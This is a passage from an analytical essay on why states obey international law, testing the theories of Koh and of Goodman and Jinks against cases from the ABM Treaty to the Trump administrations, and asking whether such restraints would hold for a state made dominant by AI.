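Koh also expects repetition to change how a state sees itself, and he explains this with seat belts. Drivers first wore them to avoid tickets and injury. Carmakers then installed alarms that sounded until the driver buckled up. Koh's children, who grew up with all this, regard wearing a seat belt as part of being a law-abiding person. He thinks South Africa changed in a similar way, from an outlaw under sanctions to a state that made international human rights part of its own law. Since a state's identity can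 change, and complying with the law may help change it, he rejects the idea that only liberal democracies take international law seriously. He notes that even Libya carefully followed the rules on letters of credit, the bank guarantees that traders use.

Both the seat belt and South African examples begin with coercion. An AI-dominant state could keep habits that it formed under pressure when it was weaker. But if states first agreed on a rule after it became dominant, nobody would be enforcing that rule against it at the start. This could be true of many rules about AI itself.

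### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1985 to 2002

Koh's main American example, in his 1997 article *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?*, is the fight over the ABM Treaty. The Chayeses used the same episode to show that leaving a treaty can be politically damaging at home, while Koh examined who resisted the Reagan administration and how. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty's ban on space-based defences did not cover new technologies such as lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's Legal Adviser, supplied the argument that the ban covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972.

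Most of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, including their leader, Gerard Smith. Arms control groups and legal scholars sided with them. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. The administration considered the new reading justified but would keep its programme within the old one.

The dispute then moved to the Senate, where Joseph Biden helped lead hearings. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the secret negotiating record and rejected the new reading in a series of speeches in March 1987. Later that year Congress in effect refused to pay for tests that the traditional reading did not allow. When the Senate approved another arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. In 1993 the Clinton administration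 formally returned to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty.

In Koh's terms, Smith and the arms control groups were norm entrepreneurs, Nunn and Biden were governmental norm sponsors, and the Senate was the forum that declared the law. The spending restriction gave their interpretation legal force at home, and the Clinton administration then accepted that interpretation as policy.

Other explanations fit the outcome about equally well. For years the Soviet Union made limits on space weapons a condition of cutting its own missiles. The lasers did not work yet, so the old reading barely restricted the programme. By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the new president, from the other party, was less interested in space weapons.

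The treaty lasted only nine more years, and American political opinion shifted before it ended. In 1999 Congress, which had defended the treaty's traditional meaning, voted by large majorities to deploy a national defence against limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. On 13 December 2001 President Bush gave notice of withdrawal. The treaty let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, and it ended on 13 June 2002. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop the withdrawal, but a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the president needed Congress's consent. Eric Posner, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that Koh had told his story of American retreat before Bush "tore up the treaty".

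George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty legally, by giving the six months' notice it required. His administration gave this notice even though some American lawyers argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, which would have freed the United States from it at once. Two months before the notice, the Pentagon had postponed several tests that might have broken the treaty. Work on interceptor silos in Alaska began two days after the treaty ended.

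The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty refutes a strong version of Koh's claim, that a rule embedded deeply enough in domestic politics will survive a determined change of policy. It is consistent with a weaker version, that the law still governs how and when a state leaves. The evidence even for this is modest, because following the procedure delayed a system that was not ready anyway. The United States also still faced possible external sanctions, since Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads, though Russia's response was mild. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, and in May 2002 he signed a new arms treaty with Bush. A better test would be whether a state observes a notice period when waiting harms its interests. Six months could matter far more to a state racing to deploy a new AI system than it did to the United States when it was building missile silos.

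Koh treated the Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians in much the same way. Benjamin Netanyahu opposed the accords and won the 1996 Israeli election, but in January 1997 he agreed to pull troops out of most of Hebron. Koh took this as a sign that the accords had become part of Israeli law and politics, although Netanyahu was also under American pressure. The two sides then missed the 1999 deadline for a final settlement, and in 2002, during the second Palestinian uprising, Israeli forces went back into the cities they had left, including Hebron. Here too, some of what the accords created outlasted the peace process, including the Palestinian Authority and the division of the West Bank into zones of control.

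### Two Trump administrations

Donald Trump's presidencies provide a better test than either of these cases because Koh published his expectations while events were still unfolding. In *The Trump administration and international law*, Koh (2018) argued that Trump had achieved less than many people believed because he did not control the transnational legal process. In *US Presidential Power and Its Limits*, a recorded discussion from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Koh summarized the book as "he's not winning".

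Koh (2018), in *International Law vs. Donald Trump*, describes an outside strategy and an inside one. Opponents outside the government challenged it in court, most prominently over its ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, while officials inside it kept applying rules that their agencies had already absorbed. Koh calls the result "resigning without leaving", in which the United States announced its departure from an agreement but stayed in and did less. For example, it was still following the Paris climate agreement's timetable for withdrawal. Koh considered this a poor outcome but thought a later government could repair it.

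The early court victories against the travel ban revealed little about the force of international law, because the lawsuits rested mainly on the Constitution and on immigration statutes. The Supreme Court also upheld a later version of the ban in June 2018. Goldsmith (2019), in *Review of Harold Hongju Koh, The Trump Administration and International Law*, concluded that Koh overstated how far the process had checked Trump.

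Martin, in *The Assumptions of Koh's Transnational Legal Process as Counter-Strategy*, noticed that the theory had changed from describing an automatic process, a natural result of states' dealings with one another, to being "a call to arms". Koh replied that it had always been both. His first lecture on the subject ended by comparing lawyers to doctors, who have a duty to treat disease as well as observe it. He added that he was not predicting that Trump would inevitably be checked. This is a fair account of his intentions, but it means the theory gives less reason to expect compliance. If compliance depends on constant effort by campaigners and lawyers, it is closer to a continuing political victory than to a habit, and an AI-dominant state would obey the law only as long as they kept winning.

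On the eve of Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Koh was still fairly confident, writing in *National Security Resilience and Reform* of patterns of lawful behaviour that "even a willful and lawless president cannot easily discard". He expected friction from judges, state governments, civil servants and allies, and even from Trump's own appointees, who would want foreign diplomats to listen to them.

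By the autumn, Koh was gloomier. In *Concentration of Power in the Executive* (2025), he counts more than a hundred lower-court rulings against the Trump administration's early measures, from judges appointed by five different presidents. Inside the executive branch, however, the administration had removed seventeen inspectors general and the top military lawyers, and had fired, suspended or pushed out tens of thousands of employees. It had also ordered that only the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of law would bind the executive branch. Koh calls Congress "remarkably compliant". He writes that government lawyers had long expanded presidential power on the assumption that any president would have "some internalized limit", a sense of duty or shame, and that Trump displayed none.

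The order on legal interpretation threatens the inside strategy because agency lawyers who must adopt the president's view of the law cannot use a different view to slow the president down. The Coast Guard's boat came ashore because officials in several departments compared what they knew and acted on an old opinion. They could still do so under the order, unless the White House had told them the opinion was wrong.

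Other writers describe a similar change. Mohanty and Ranjan (2026), in *Trump 2.0*, accept that officials weakened several of Trump's policies in his first term, but think his administration is overcoming their resistance in the second. They warn that path dependence may also entrench hostile changes, which could then outlast the government that made them. Kaye (2026) finds the second term worse for international institutions than even the most pessimistic observers had thought likely. Chatham House, in *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026), finds no ready legal justification for the American intervention in Venezuela, the attacks on small boats near its coast or the strike on Iranian nuclear installations.

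The outside strategy was still in use in the summer of 2026, in a suit that three judges of the International Criminal Court brought in a federal court in New York over American sanctions against the ICC's staff. In *Expert Declaration of Harold Hongju Koh in Support of Plaintiffs*, Koh (2026) told the New York court that the sanctions put the United States in breach of many of its international obligations. In 2021 he had taken part in the Biden administration's decision to lift an earlier set of sanctions on the ICC, which brought American policy closer to those obligations until the next administration reversed it.

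The internal restraints on the American government weakened while other states could still retaliate against it. A state could therefore lose its legal habits through ordinary politics before it became dominant, and once dominant it would have few internal restraints on breaking international law.

### Unexplained habits, chosen cases and the value of argument

Koh names several mechanisms that habituate officials to international law, including legal advisers' mandates, standard procedures and links between issues, and the Coast Guard case shows them working. Posner's objection that Koh never explains this habituation is therefore too harsh. In Posner's summary, judges and bureaucrats somehow come to obey international law even when a cost-benefit analysis favours a breach. Koh does leave out the psychology, which Hopf's account of unreflective habit could supply.

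These mechanisms explain the behavior of agencies much better than that of leaders. A president deciding whether to bomb another country does not follow a standard procedure. In *Law and "Stickiness" in the Times of the Great Unglued* (Opinio Juris, 2018), Frederic Sourgens finds the theory valuable but wants it to explain what makes the process of complying "sticky". As Koh reports, Sourgens also feared that sustained contempt for international law could break down the parts of government that keep it in place. Koh replied that he hoped such fears were premature. The firings of 2025 suggest that Sourgens had identified a real danger.

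A habit of obeying domestic law has a further limit, seen in Hong Kong. It protects an international rule only while domestic law contains that rule. Koh has written that internalized norms become habits that are "surprisingly hard to break". *Applying Harold Koh's Transnational Legal Model to Current Human Rights Challenges*, a 2021 essay by the former American human rights official Michael Posner, used this idea to explain why Beijing was finding it so difficult to make Hong Kong's people accept authoritarian rule. They had a deep-seated culture of obeying the law, with independent courts and a free press. But Beijing had already imposed a national security law in 2020, and in November 2024 a Hong Kong court sentenced 45 democracy activists under it. The courts had kept applying the law after Beijing changed it.

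Eric Posner also complains that Koh argues by example, and that in every example a liberal rule wins. Murphy (2018), in *Trump vs. International Law*, likewise calls Koh's book on Trump "an unabashedly progressive manifesto". One of Koh's examples is the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which activists, an American senator and the Canadian government helped to produce in the 1990s. Koh noted that the United States had not signed but had promised to do so by 2006, and thought it might fully absorb the treaty's rules within a decade. But the United States did not sign by 2006, and in 2024 it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

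Koh's best defense is that he claims less than his critics suppose. He concedes that the process works "sporadically" and lists Cambodia, Bosnia and Rwanda among its spectacular failures. A few well-described cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it works. We need broader evidence for that, such as Simmons's finding that states with a stronger rule of law at home breached their IMF commitments less often.

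Posner also cites a case that seems to count against Koh. In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice refused to let a UN Security Council resolution on terrorist financing override European standards of fair procedure. Posner reads this as Europeans preferring their own values to international law. But the court drew on the European Convention on Human Rights, which is itself a treaty. The court had internalized one international rule so firmly that it would not let another override it. This fits Koh's theory reasonably well, although it also shows that internalization doesn't guarantee compliance with international law as a whole. An AI-dominant state could sincerely cite its own constitutional principles when refusing to carry out an international decision.

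Monica Hakimi, a legal scholar who reviewed Koh's book on Trump, objects that Koh and most of his opponents miss much of international law's value by judging it on whether states obey it and whether it produces the results it prescribes. In her view, law also commits people to a shared way of arguing about public power, and lets people in different countries discuss what is happening, why, and whether anyone should act. She thinks this practice is worth having even where nobody can measure its effect on behaviour, and that it was deteriorating under Trump.

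Hakimi grants that part of her point, about law's diffuse influence on behaviour, is arguably implicit in Koh. Koh can also reply that interpretation, the middle step of his process, consists of the kind of argument she values. A weak neighbour of an AI-dominant state would also care more about whether it was invaded than about how well the state justified its conduct.

Her objection is a useful reason to check whether a government that breaks a rule still offers a legal excuse, since an excuse gives its critics something to answer in court or in the legislature. According to Chatham House, Trump explained the operations of his second term by national interests and denied that international law was relevant to Washington. A count of breaches would treat that denial the same as a bad legal excuse, but the denial is worse for Koh's process because it leaves no interpretation for a forum to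 reject.

### If the dominant state refuses to take part

Abroad, an AI-dominant state could refuse the first step almost completely by leaving international organizations, rejecting the jurisdiction of their courts and declining to discuss its conduct. Mohanty and Ranjan report that the second Trump administration withdrew from 66 international organizations in one review. A state therefore does not need dominance to refuse on this scale, though dominance would reduce the consequences and make refusal easier to sustain.

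The government would find it harder to refuse to interact at home, because it cannot choose whether somebody sues it, though the courts may still not decide the case. The members of Congress who challenged the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty never got a ruling on their argument. In 1979 the Supreme Court likewise declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty by himself. Koh points out that none of the justices endorsed a general presidential power to end every treaty alone, and he proposes that leaving an agreement should require about as much participation by Congress as joining it did. In 2023 Congress applied a similar rule to NATO, forbidding a president to withdraw without its permission. Such a law prevents one person from deciding alone to stop interacting, and it doesn't depend on help from foreign states.

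Courts could continue to interpret international rules as long as they were independent, but their interpretations would depend on the judges. In 2006 Koh divided the Supreme Court into "transnationalists", who wanted American courts to help build a global legal system, and "nationalists", who left international law largely to Congress and the president. He expected the next appointments to settle the matter. Trump later appointed three justices. Whether a statute restrains a government or permits its conduct can therefore depend on who interprets it.

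Once a state was dominant, statutes, manuals and precedents already in force would stay until somebody changed them, but new international rules would enter domestic law slowly, if at all. A government can adopt a rule without joining a treaty. In 2011 the Obama administration announced that "out of a sense of legal obligation" it would apply certain guarantees to prisoners in international armed conflicts. Koh describes how convictions like this one turned from policy into law over time. But the announcement also mentioned the safety of captured American soldiers. That reason depends on an enemy being able to capture them, so it would matter less to a dominant state that fought mainly with machines.

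Secrecy could keep the process from starting at home. Koh observes that presidents can use special forces, cyberweapons and artificial intelligence with almost no oversight from Congress. Officials might keep applying the old rules to familiar matters such as refugees and territorial waters, while the state's newest and most powerful capabilities led to no disputes, judgments or procedures that people could get used to.

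## Social pressure among states

Governments sometimes adopt a rule because states they regard as similar have adopted it, though nobody has threatened them or convinced them that the rule is a good one. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this process *acculturation*. They think legal scholars neglected it because most explained compliance either by rewards and punishments or by argument.

An AI-dominant state could ignore threats and decline to argue, but its officials might still dislike being the odd ones out. How far this would restrain them depends on why they dislike it. Dominance removes the fear of what other states will do, but it may not remove the discomfort of breaking a rule that countries like theirs follow.

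### Coercion, persuasion and acculturation

*How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) distinguishes three ways to change what a state does. A government that sets up an official human rights commission has responded to *coercion* if a lender made the commission a condition of a loan. Coercion here includes material rewards as well as punishments, and Goodman and Jinks later renamed it *material inducement*. The government has responded to *persuasion* if its officials examined the case for a commission and came to believe in it. It has responded to *acculturation* if they set one up because modern states have one, without seriously weighing its merits or what the state stood to gain or lose materially.

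Acculturation works through two kinds of pressure. *Cognitive* pressures arise in an official's own mind. People copy practices that everyone around them takes for granted, and they feel uneasy when their conduct clashes with their beliefs or with the role they think they have. Psychologists call this unease cognitive dissonance. *Social* pressures come from the group, which can shame or shun members that deviate and reward those that conform with status and approval. Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, add that people experience both kinds of pressure as burdens, though they don't weigh them precisely.

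A target is more likely to conform when the group matters more to it, when it has more contact with the group, and when the group is larger. A finance official who trained abroad, meets foreign counterparts every month and hopes for a post at an international bank should therefore feel more pressure than a provincial police chief who never meets a foreigner. The theory is about individuals like these. "States, as such, are not socialized", Goodman and Jinks write, because a state's practice reflects the socialization of particular people within it.

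They expect acculturation to work slowly but produce lasting results, though they do not claim it is the most effective of the three mechanisms. They also think changes brought about by coercion or persuasion are hard to sustain without some acculturation. The durability of its results is the most promising part of the theory for a state that others can no longer coerce.

### Britain and the Genocide Convention

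Britain's slow acceptance of the Genocide Convention is one of the best-documented cases of social pressure on a powerful state. The legal historian Brian Simpson reconstructed it from government archives in *Britain and the Genocide Convention* (2002). Alvarez's *Do States Socialize?* (2005) used Simpson's history to test Goodman and Jinks's theory, and Goodman and Jinks used the same material in their reply.

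Britain nearly voted against the draft Genocide Convention in 1948, although it had just helped defeat a genocidal regime and had no wish to protect a future option to commit genocide. In February 1948 the Lord Chancellor said that a convention was probably unnecessary and might weaken the condemnation of genocide if few states joined. No other government was so dismissive, and British officials began to find their position embarrassing. That December the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that failing to vote for the text would put Britain in a minority with South Africa and the Slav states. Britain voted in favour but did not ratify the treaty until 1970.

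Ratification took another 22 years, mainly because the convention would have required changes to Britain's extradition arrangements. The Home Office kept obstructing it for fear of weakening political asylum. The Foreign Office favoured joining but rejected the obvious compromise, a formal reservation on asylum. A new Labour government reversed the policy. By then, supporters of ratification were arguing that Britain's prestige was suffering and that it should not remain among the last holdouts alongside apartheid South Africa.

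No state was going to punish Britain for staying out, so it seems to have joined largely out of embarrassment, which Simpson calls "always a powerful motive in British diplomacy". But some of that embarrassment had practical consequences. A 1952 joint memorandum by the two ministries warned that refusal would provide "useful propaganda to the Communists". Britain was competing with the Soviet Union for the support of other governments, and losing standing could have helped its rival. An AI-dominant state would have less reason to worry about a rival's propaganda.

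The case also suggests how weak the pressure can be. A law-abiding state took more than two decades to join a treaty whose central rule it already accepted, even though joining required no great sacrifice. Officials who wanted to delay could point out that the United States had not ratified either. A leading state that stays outside a treaty makes it easier for others to stay out, which shrinks the group that could make the leading state feel isolated.

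Alvarez thinks the officials in this story were less like mimics than Goodman and Jinks suppose. The officials discussed specific advantages and drawbacks, and would probably have said they were serving Britain's interests. Goodman and Jinks reply that the officials who worried about reputation were not assessing the merits of banning genocide. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because an official who calculates what the country will lose by being unpopular is closer to responding to a sanction than to following a habit.

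### Evidence that states copy one another

Goodman and Jinks rely more on worldwide patterns than on single cases. Studies of how individual countries wrote their constitutions would each find different personalities and quarrels, yet national constitutions have become strikingly similar. Sociologists call such convergence *isomorphism*. Goodman and Jinks find it in education, environmental protection, human rights and the military, often with little relation to each country's needs.

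*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), by the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, examines when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. The sociologists estimated how a country's chance of adopting women's suffrage in a given period depended on domestic conditions and on its links to the rest of the world. Domestic political and organizational conditions mattered less as the century went on, and international influences mattered more. Countries that adopted women's suffrage early generally did so after a domestic political struggle. Later, it became a standard feature of a state, and many newly independent countries had it from the start.

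This pattern fits acculturation, but also other explanations. Some governments may have been persuaded that women deserved the vote, and others may have wanted aid or recognition from states that already had equal suffrage. Because all three mechanisms lead to the same law, Goodman and Jinks look for indirect signs. In *Socializing States* (2013), the book that developed their theory, they expect acculturation to depend on a state's international ties and the number of earlier adopters, but not on how vulnerable the state is to powerful countries.

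Another sign is *decoupling*, in which a state formally adopts a rule without the matching practice. A government persuaded of the rule's merits would presumably try to carry it out, so a persistent gap between law and practice is evidence against persuasion. It isn't evidence against coercion, because a government that signs a treaty to obtain a loan also has reason to do the minimum. The claim that acculturation differs from material inducement therefore depends mostly on the finding about vulnerability.

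Most of this research also asks why states adopt new laws and institutions. Many of the adopters were young or weak states joining an established society. An AI-dominant state would instead be deciding whether to keep an old rule that had become inconvenient, and its dominance would increase the temptation to cheat. Alvarez suggests that acculturation is most plausible where states merely need to coordinate, and that states tempted to cheat may need persuasion or coercion.

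### Signing without changing

Decoupling, in which states copy one another's promises without changing their behavior, is useful evidence for Goodman and Jinks. It is also the main objection to relying on acculturation, because social pressure that works this way produces only formal commitments.

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared treaty ratification with practice in 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that ratified a treaty did not reliably behave better than otherwise similar countries that had not, and sometimes they behaved worse. One explanation she offered was that ratification lets a government express a commitment, which relieves the pressure on it to change. In *Sophisticated Constructivism in Human Rights Compliance Theory*, Stubbins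 Bates (2014) describes how scholars who had expected ratification to lead towards compliance had to revise their models because of such statistical work.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression from 1976 to 1999. They agreed that many governments ratified treaties for show, sometimes while their conduct worsened. But they also found that the growing legitimacy of human rights strengthened international campaign groups, and that practices improved where a country had more links to these groups. They called this the paradox of empty promises. Goodman and Jinks welcomed the result as broadly consistent with their theory, though they had reservations about how the study measured abuse.

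Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors such as Amnesty International had become stricter. They looked harder and in more places, and classified more acts as abuse. A country whose conduct stayed the same could therefore receive worse scores in later years, after it had ratified more treaties. When Fariss adjusted for the changing standard, states that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture had better practices on average than those that had not.

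So ratifying that treaty may have looked harmful largely because of the scoring. This weakens the claim that empty promises make matters worse, but it doesn't show that the promises caused the improvement. The states that joined may have been the ones already inclined to comply, as was partly true of the IMF's Article VIII.

In *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, Goodman and Jinks (2008) replied to the charge that acculturation entrenches non-compliance. They argue that acculturation generally does not block deeper reform and will often help it. They had already described several ways this could happen in their 2005 exchange with Alvarez and Koh.

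A treaty or constitutional right that a government adopts for show can strengthen its opponents at home by giving campaigners legitimacy and citizens a basis for complaints. Public promises also have what the social theorist Jon Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Audiences come to expect the government to do what it said, and some officials adjust their beliefs to match their public statements because the contradiction is uncomfortable. Other states also learn that a signature proves little, so they begin to withhold praise until a government passes laws to carry out the treaty, and later until its record improves.

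Only some of these processes would still work under AI dominance. Foreign governments could keep raising their standards for praise, but a dominant state would lose little by failing to meet them. Domestic campaigners could still invoke the state's promises if its courts and elections still functioned, and its officials could still feel the contradiction between those promises and its conduct. A treaty the state signed half-heartedly before it became dominant could therefore matter more than its government intended.

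Goodman and Jinks suggest that a lasting global culture of human rights might take another twenty to forty years, though they note that acculturation has sometimes moved quickly, as with decolonization. Alvarez doubts that policymakers will take much comfort from a process that could last beyond their lifetimes. The delay would matter even more for rules about AI, because a state could become dominant before its officials had absorbed those rules.

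### Alvarez, Koh and the problem of power

Alvarez calls Goodman and Jinks's original account "oddly depopulated". They say little about the stubborn individuals, rival ministries and legal objections that determine what Britain does in Simpson's history. Goodman and Jinks largely accept the point. They agree that scholars need case studies to learn whom acculturation affects and under what conditions, but they regard that as a separate task from identifying the mechanism.

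Alvarez also worries that a theory recommending pressure to conform may strengthen the charge that human rights are a form of neocolonialism. Global human rights standards tend to favour Western priorities, with more attention to civil and political rights than to the economic and social rights that many developing countries have emphasized. He finds it paradoxical to use unthinking conformity to promote personal autonomy.

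Goodman and Jinks answer that acculturation imposes less than coercion does, and that it has often spread ideas that powerful states did not favour. Decolonization and economic and social rights spread in much the same way as norms that suited powerful states. They add that powerful states are often late to adopt human rights rules, which suggests to them that weak states can influence strong ones.

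That last observation can support the opposite conclusion. A powerful state may adopt a rule late because its weaker neighbours slowly win it over, or because its power lets it hold out longer. The United States took forty years to ratify the Genocide Convention. If power lengthens the delay, a state far more powerful than any before it might resist indefinitely. Decolonization is also a doubtful example of social influence alone, since colonial powers faced damaging rebellions and pressure from both superpowers.

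Koh's own theory traces how disputes bring rules into domestic law. His reply in the same exchange, *Internalization Through Socialization* (2005), was broadly sympathetic, but he described acculturation as "really an intermediate way between coercion and persuasion". On this view, a state that conforms for social reasons has only partly internalized the rule, and persuasion should remain the goal. Goodman and Jinks respond that acculturation is a process and need not end in shallow acceptance. They argue that people can come to hold a norm completely because everyone around them takes it for granted.

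Their answer is convincing for individuals. Most people who would never eat human flesh did not reach that view by weighing arguments. Koh's distinction still matters for a dominant state, because officials who follow a rule only to fit in have no reason to keep following it if the group changes or stops mattering to them.

Koh also pointed out that a state's position in international society affects how it responds to pressure, citing the United States, China and North Korea. Goodman and Jinks agreed but treated such differences as secondary to describing the mechanism, although position is the central issue for an AI-dominant state.

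### Whose approval would a dominant state want?

A dominant state might still want the approval of its allies, of countries with a similar culture or political system, and of foreign scientists and business leaders whom its elite admires. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) describes influence as depending on social power as much as material power. A government that wanted others to follow willingly would have reason to protect its reputation even if it could defeat them all.

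A state that seeks approval to gain influence is responding to an external sanction, which dominance weakens. Suppose breaking a rule would bring the state a gain of 2, in arbitrary units, and a loss of 3 from reduced standing. Of that loss, 2.5 comes from deals that other states would no longer offer, and 0.5 from the leaders' dislike of being despised. The state keeps the rule while it needs the deals. Once it no longer needs them, the loss falls to 0.5 and breaking the rule becomes worthwhile.

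The remaining 0.5 is also less secure than it looks, because disapproval can only influence leaders if it reaches them. Weak states may be afraid to criticize a dominant one, or may praise it to win favours. Its leaders could then break a rule and hear mostly praise. If they recognized the praise as flattery, they might not be satisfied by it, but they would not learn from it which acts their neighbours resented.

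In Goodman and Jinks's account, social pressure depends on how much the target identifies with those applying it. Britain did not want to stand with South Africa because it thought of itself as one of the respectable Western democracies. Leaders of an AI-dominant state might decide that their country no longer had any peers, so that being alone in a vote seemed natural. They could also keep seeing their country as part of an old alliance, especially if their officials still met allied officials every week. A dominant state could easily maintain this contact, which is one of the conditions for acculturation, but it could also end it.

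Past sanctions may also have weakened the social motive. Stubbins Bates reports Goodman and Jinks's warning that the mechanisms can interfere with one another, because material incentives can reduce people's altruistic motives. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, lateness rose sharply, apparently because parents now saw late collection as a service they could buy. It stayed high after the centres withdrew the fine.

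If governments react like these parents, rules that other states once backed with modest penalties could be especially fragile when the penalties disappear. But day-care fines are a distant comparison, because states often condemn a breach while they punish it, so a sanction can reinforce the message that the act is wrong. Koh's seat-belt example also suggests that penalties can strengthen commitment to a rule, since a habit that began with tickets later became part of how people saw themselves.

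### When the strongest state sets the standard

Very powerful states can come under social pressure, but they also shape what other states regard as normal. In *Socialization and hegemonic power*, Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) studied how a hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate world politics, gets other states to accept its preferred order. It can change their incentives through threats and rewards. It can also change what their leaders believe, which Ikenberry and Kupchan call socialization.

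They describe three routes. The hegemon may persuade foreign elites through diplomacy, cultural exchange and education, so that their beliefs change before their policies do. It may first induce leaders to change policy, after which they adopt matching beliefs to justify themselves at home or to reconcile their beliefs with their actions. Or it may occupy a country and rebuild its institutions, as the United States did in Japan and West Germany, until the local elite accepts them as its own.

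Ikenberry and Kupchan found that persuasion alone seldom worked in the cases they examined. At the end of the First World War, crowds in Britain and France cheered President Woodrow Wilson's plan for a peace based on disarmament, self-determination and a league of nations. Their governments accepted parts of it but insisted on harsher terms for Germany than Wilson wanted. Ikenberry and Kupchan attribute this partly to the fact that conservative governments had won the war and stayed in power, and partly to the fact that the United States did not offer economic or military help. After the Second World War, the United States backed its ideas with such help, European elites were looking for new ideas, and American norms took hold much more firmly.

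An AI-dominant state could offer or threaten far more than Wilson could. It could change the standard by which other states judged it, so that once-shameful conduct seemed ordinary. Acculturation would then lead other states to copy the dominant state, rather than the reverse. Goodman and Jinks accept that acculturation can spread bad norms as readily as good ones.

Past hegemons only partly controlled the international order. According to *Notes on Hegemony and Symbolic Capital* (2012), the United States promoted a broadly liberal order after 1945, and the George W. Bush administration later tried to remake it along neoconservative lines but generally failed. Ikenberry and Kupchan stress that socialization works in both directions. A hegemon's leaders may revise principles that others reject, or work out a compromise.

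Others can also use these ideas against the state that spread them. Britain taught liberal principles to the Indian elite, which made its rule easier for a time, but Indian nationalists later used those principles against the empire. The United States spent decades urging Europeans to give up their colonies and accept self-determination. When it intervened more in poorer countries in the 1960s and 1970s, European leaders had reason to question its sincerity.

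Accusations of hypocrisy would do less material damage to an AI-dominant state than to a less powerful one. But a government that has promoted a rule abroad has usually taught it to its own citizens too, and they can repeat the accusation at home. This gives weak states some reason to obtain clear public commitments from a state that may become dominant while it still needs their support.

Ikenberry and Kupchan acknowledge that coercion and socialization often produce the same behaviour, so the two are hard to tell apart while the hegemon is strong. The difference should be easiest to see when the hegemon declines. If other states keep following its norms after it can no longer enforce them, they have probably internalized those norms. AI dominance would similarly test whether the leading state had internalized norms, since other states would lose their power to punish it. Ikenberry and Kupchan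 thought that norms could outlast the power behind them, but they studied the early years of hegemony and left its decline for others to study.

### Pressures that need no audience

Cognitive pressures are the most likely to persist once a state is dominant, because they do not depend on other states' ability to punish it. An official can feel uneasy about a breach that no foreigner will ever discover. People can also keep following a practice because they have never imagined an alternative.

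Goodman and Jinks support their claim about durability with an experiment that the sociologist Lynne Zucker reported in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977). Zucker put people in a dark room and asked them to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but it seemed to drift in the dark, so participants looked to others for guidance. Some believed they were working with another individual, and others believed they were in an organization where the other person held an official position. The more official the setting, the more faithfully participants adopted the earlier judgments, passed them on to newcomers and resisted later attempts to change them.

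Nobody had to punish the participants for disagreeing, which offers some hope that officials will follow legal rules they learn as simply the way their department works. But the participants gained nothing by giving a different answer, whereas a dominant state could gain a great deal by breaking a treaty, so the experiment is better evidence about routine matters than about cases where a state would benefit from breaking the law.

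People can also reduce dissonance by changing their beliefs instead of their conduct. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials still knew that torture was banned, and government memoranda narrowed its definition so that harsh interrogations could continue. Stubbins Bates cites the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink's view that the ban still influenced what officials did. It influenced their excuses more than it protected the prisoners. The contradiction may trouble a government more if obeying the law is part of its national self-image.

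Mimicry has a different limit, because a state can only copy what other states already do. Diplomats in an AI-dominant state could follow centuries of shared practice on embassies and passports, but officials running a military or surveillance capability that no other country had would have no foreign counterparts whose restraint they could copy.

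## Government lawyers as carriers of legal habit

*Bureaucratic legalism* is the practice of routing state decisions through lawyers, written rules and clearance procedures. It builds on the bureaucratic routine that the Chayeses described. An official in Washington who runs a capability that no other country has cannot copy foreign colleagues, but still needs clearance from government lawyers. Because this practice does not depend on a foreign power, it is one of the restraints more likely to outlast external sanctions.

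Since 2001, the United States has tortured prisoners and killed suspected drug smugglers at sea. Most international lawyers consider both plainly illegal, and the victims' own governments could do little in return. In each case, some government lawyers objected and others wrote an opinion approving the plan. The objectors largely prevailed on torture, though it took more than six years. They have not stopped the killings at sea, which began in September 2025 and were still going on at the end of November 2026.

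### Who reviews what

The State Department's Legal Adviser runs the office that advises American diplomats on international law. Before negotiating a binding agreement, diplomats need written authority under a procedure called Circular 175, and their request must include a legal memorandum.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department, tells the president and the agencies what the law allows them to do. The executive branch generally treats OLC's opinions as binding, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly Boat Strikes*. Its view therefore usually prevails when other government lawyers disagree.

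Military lawyers, or judge advocates, are uniformed officers who work alongside commanders. The departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force each have a Judge Advocate General, who is the senior judge advocate, and a civilian general counsel, whom the president appoints. Judge advocates help write the *rules of engagement*, the orders that set when and against whom forces may fire. These rules combine law with policy and are often stricter than the law requires.

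### One operation, from proposal to launch

Suppose a regional command proposes a drone strike on a warehouse at a foreign port because it believes an armed group stores missiles in the building. The command's judge advocate sees the plan first and asks whether the warehouse is a military target and whether the strike would kill too many civilians for the military gain. An objection at this stage usually changes the plan. Planners may move the strike to night, when the dockworkers have gone home, or choose a smaller warhead.

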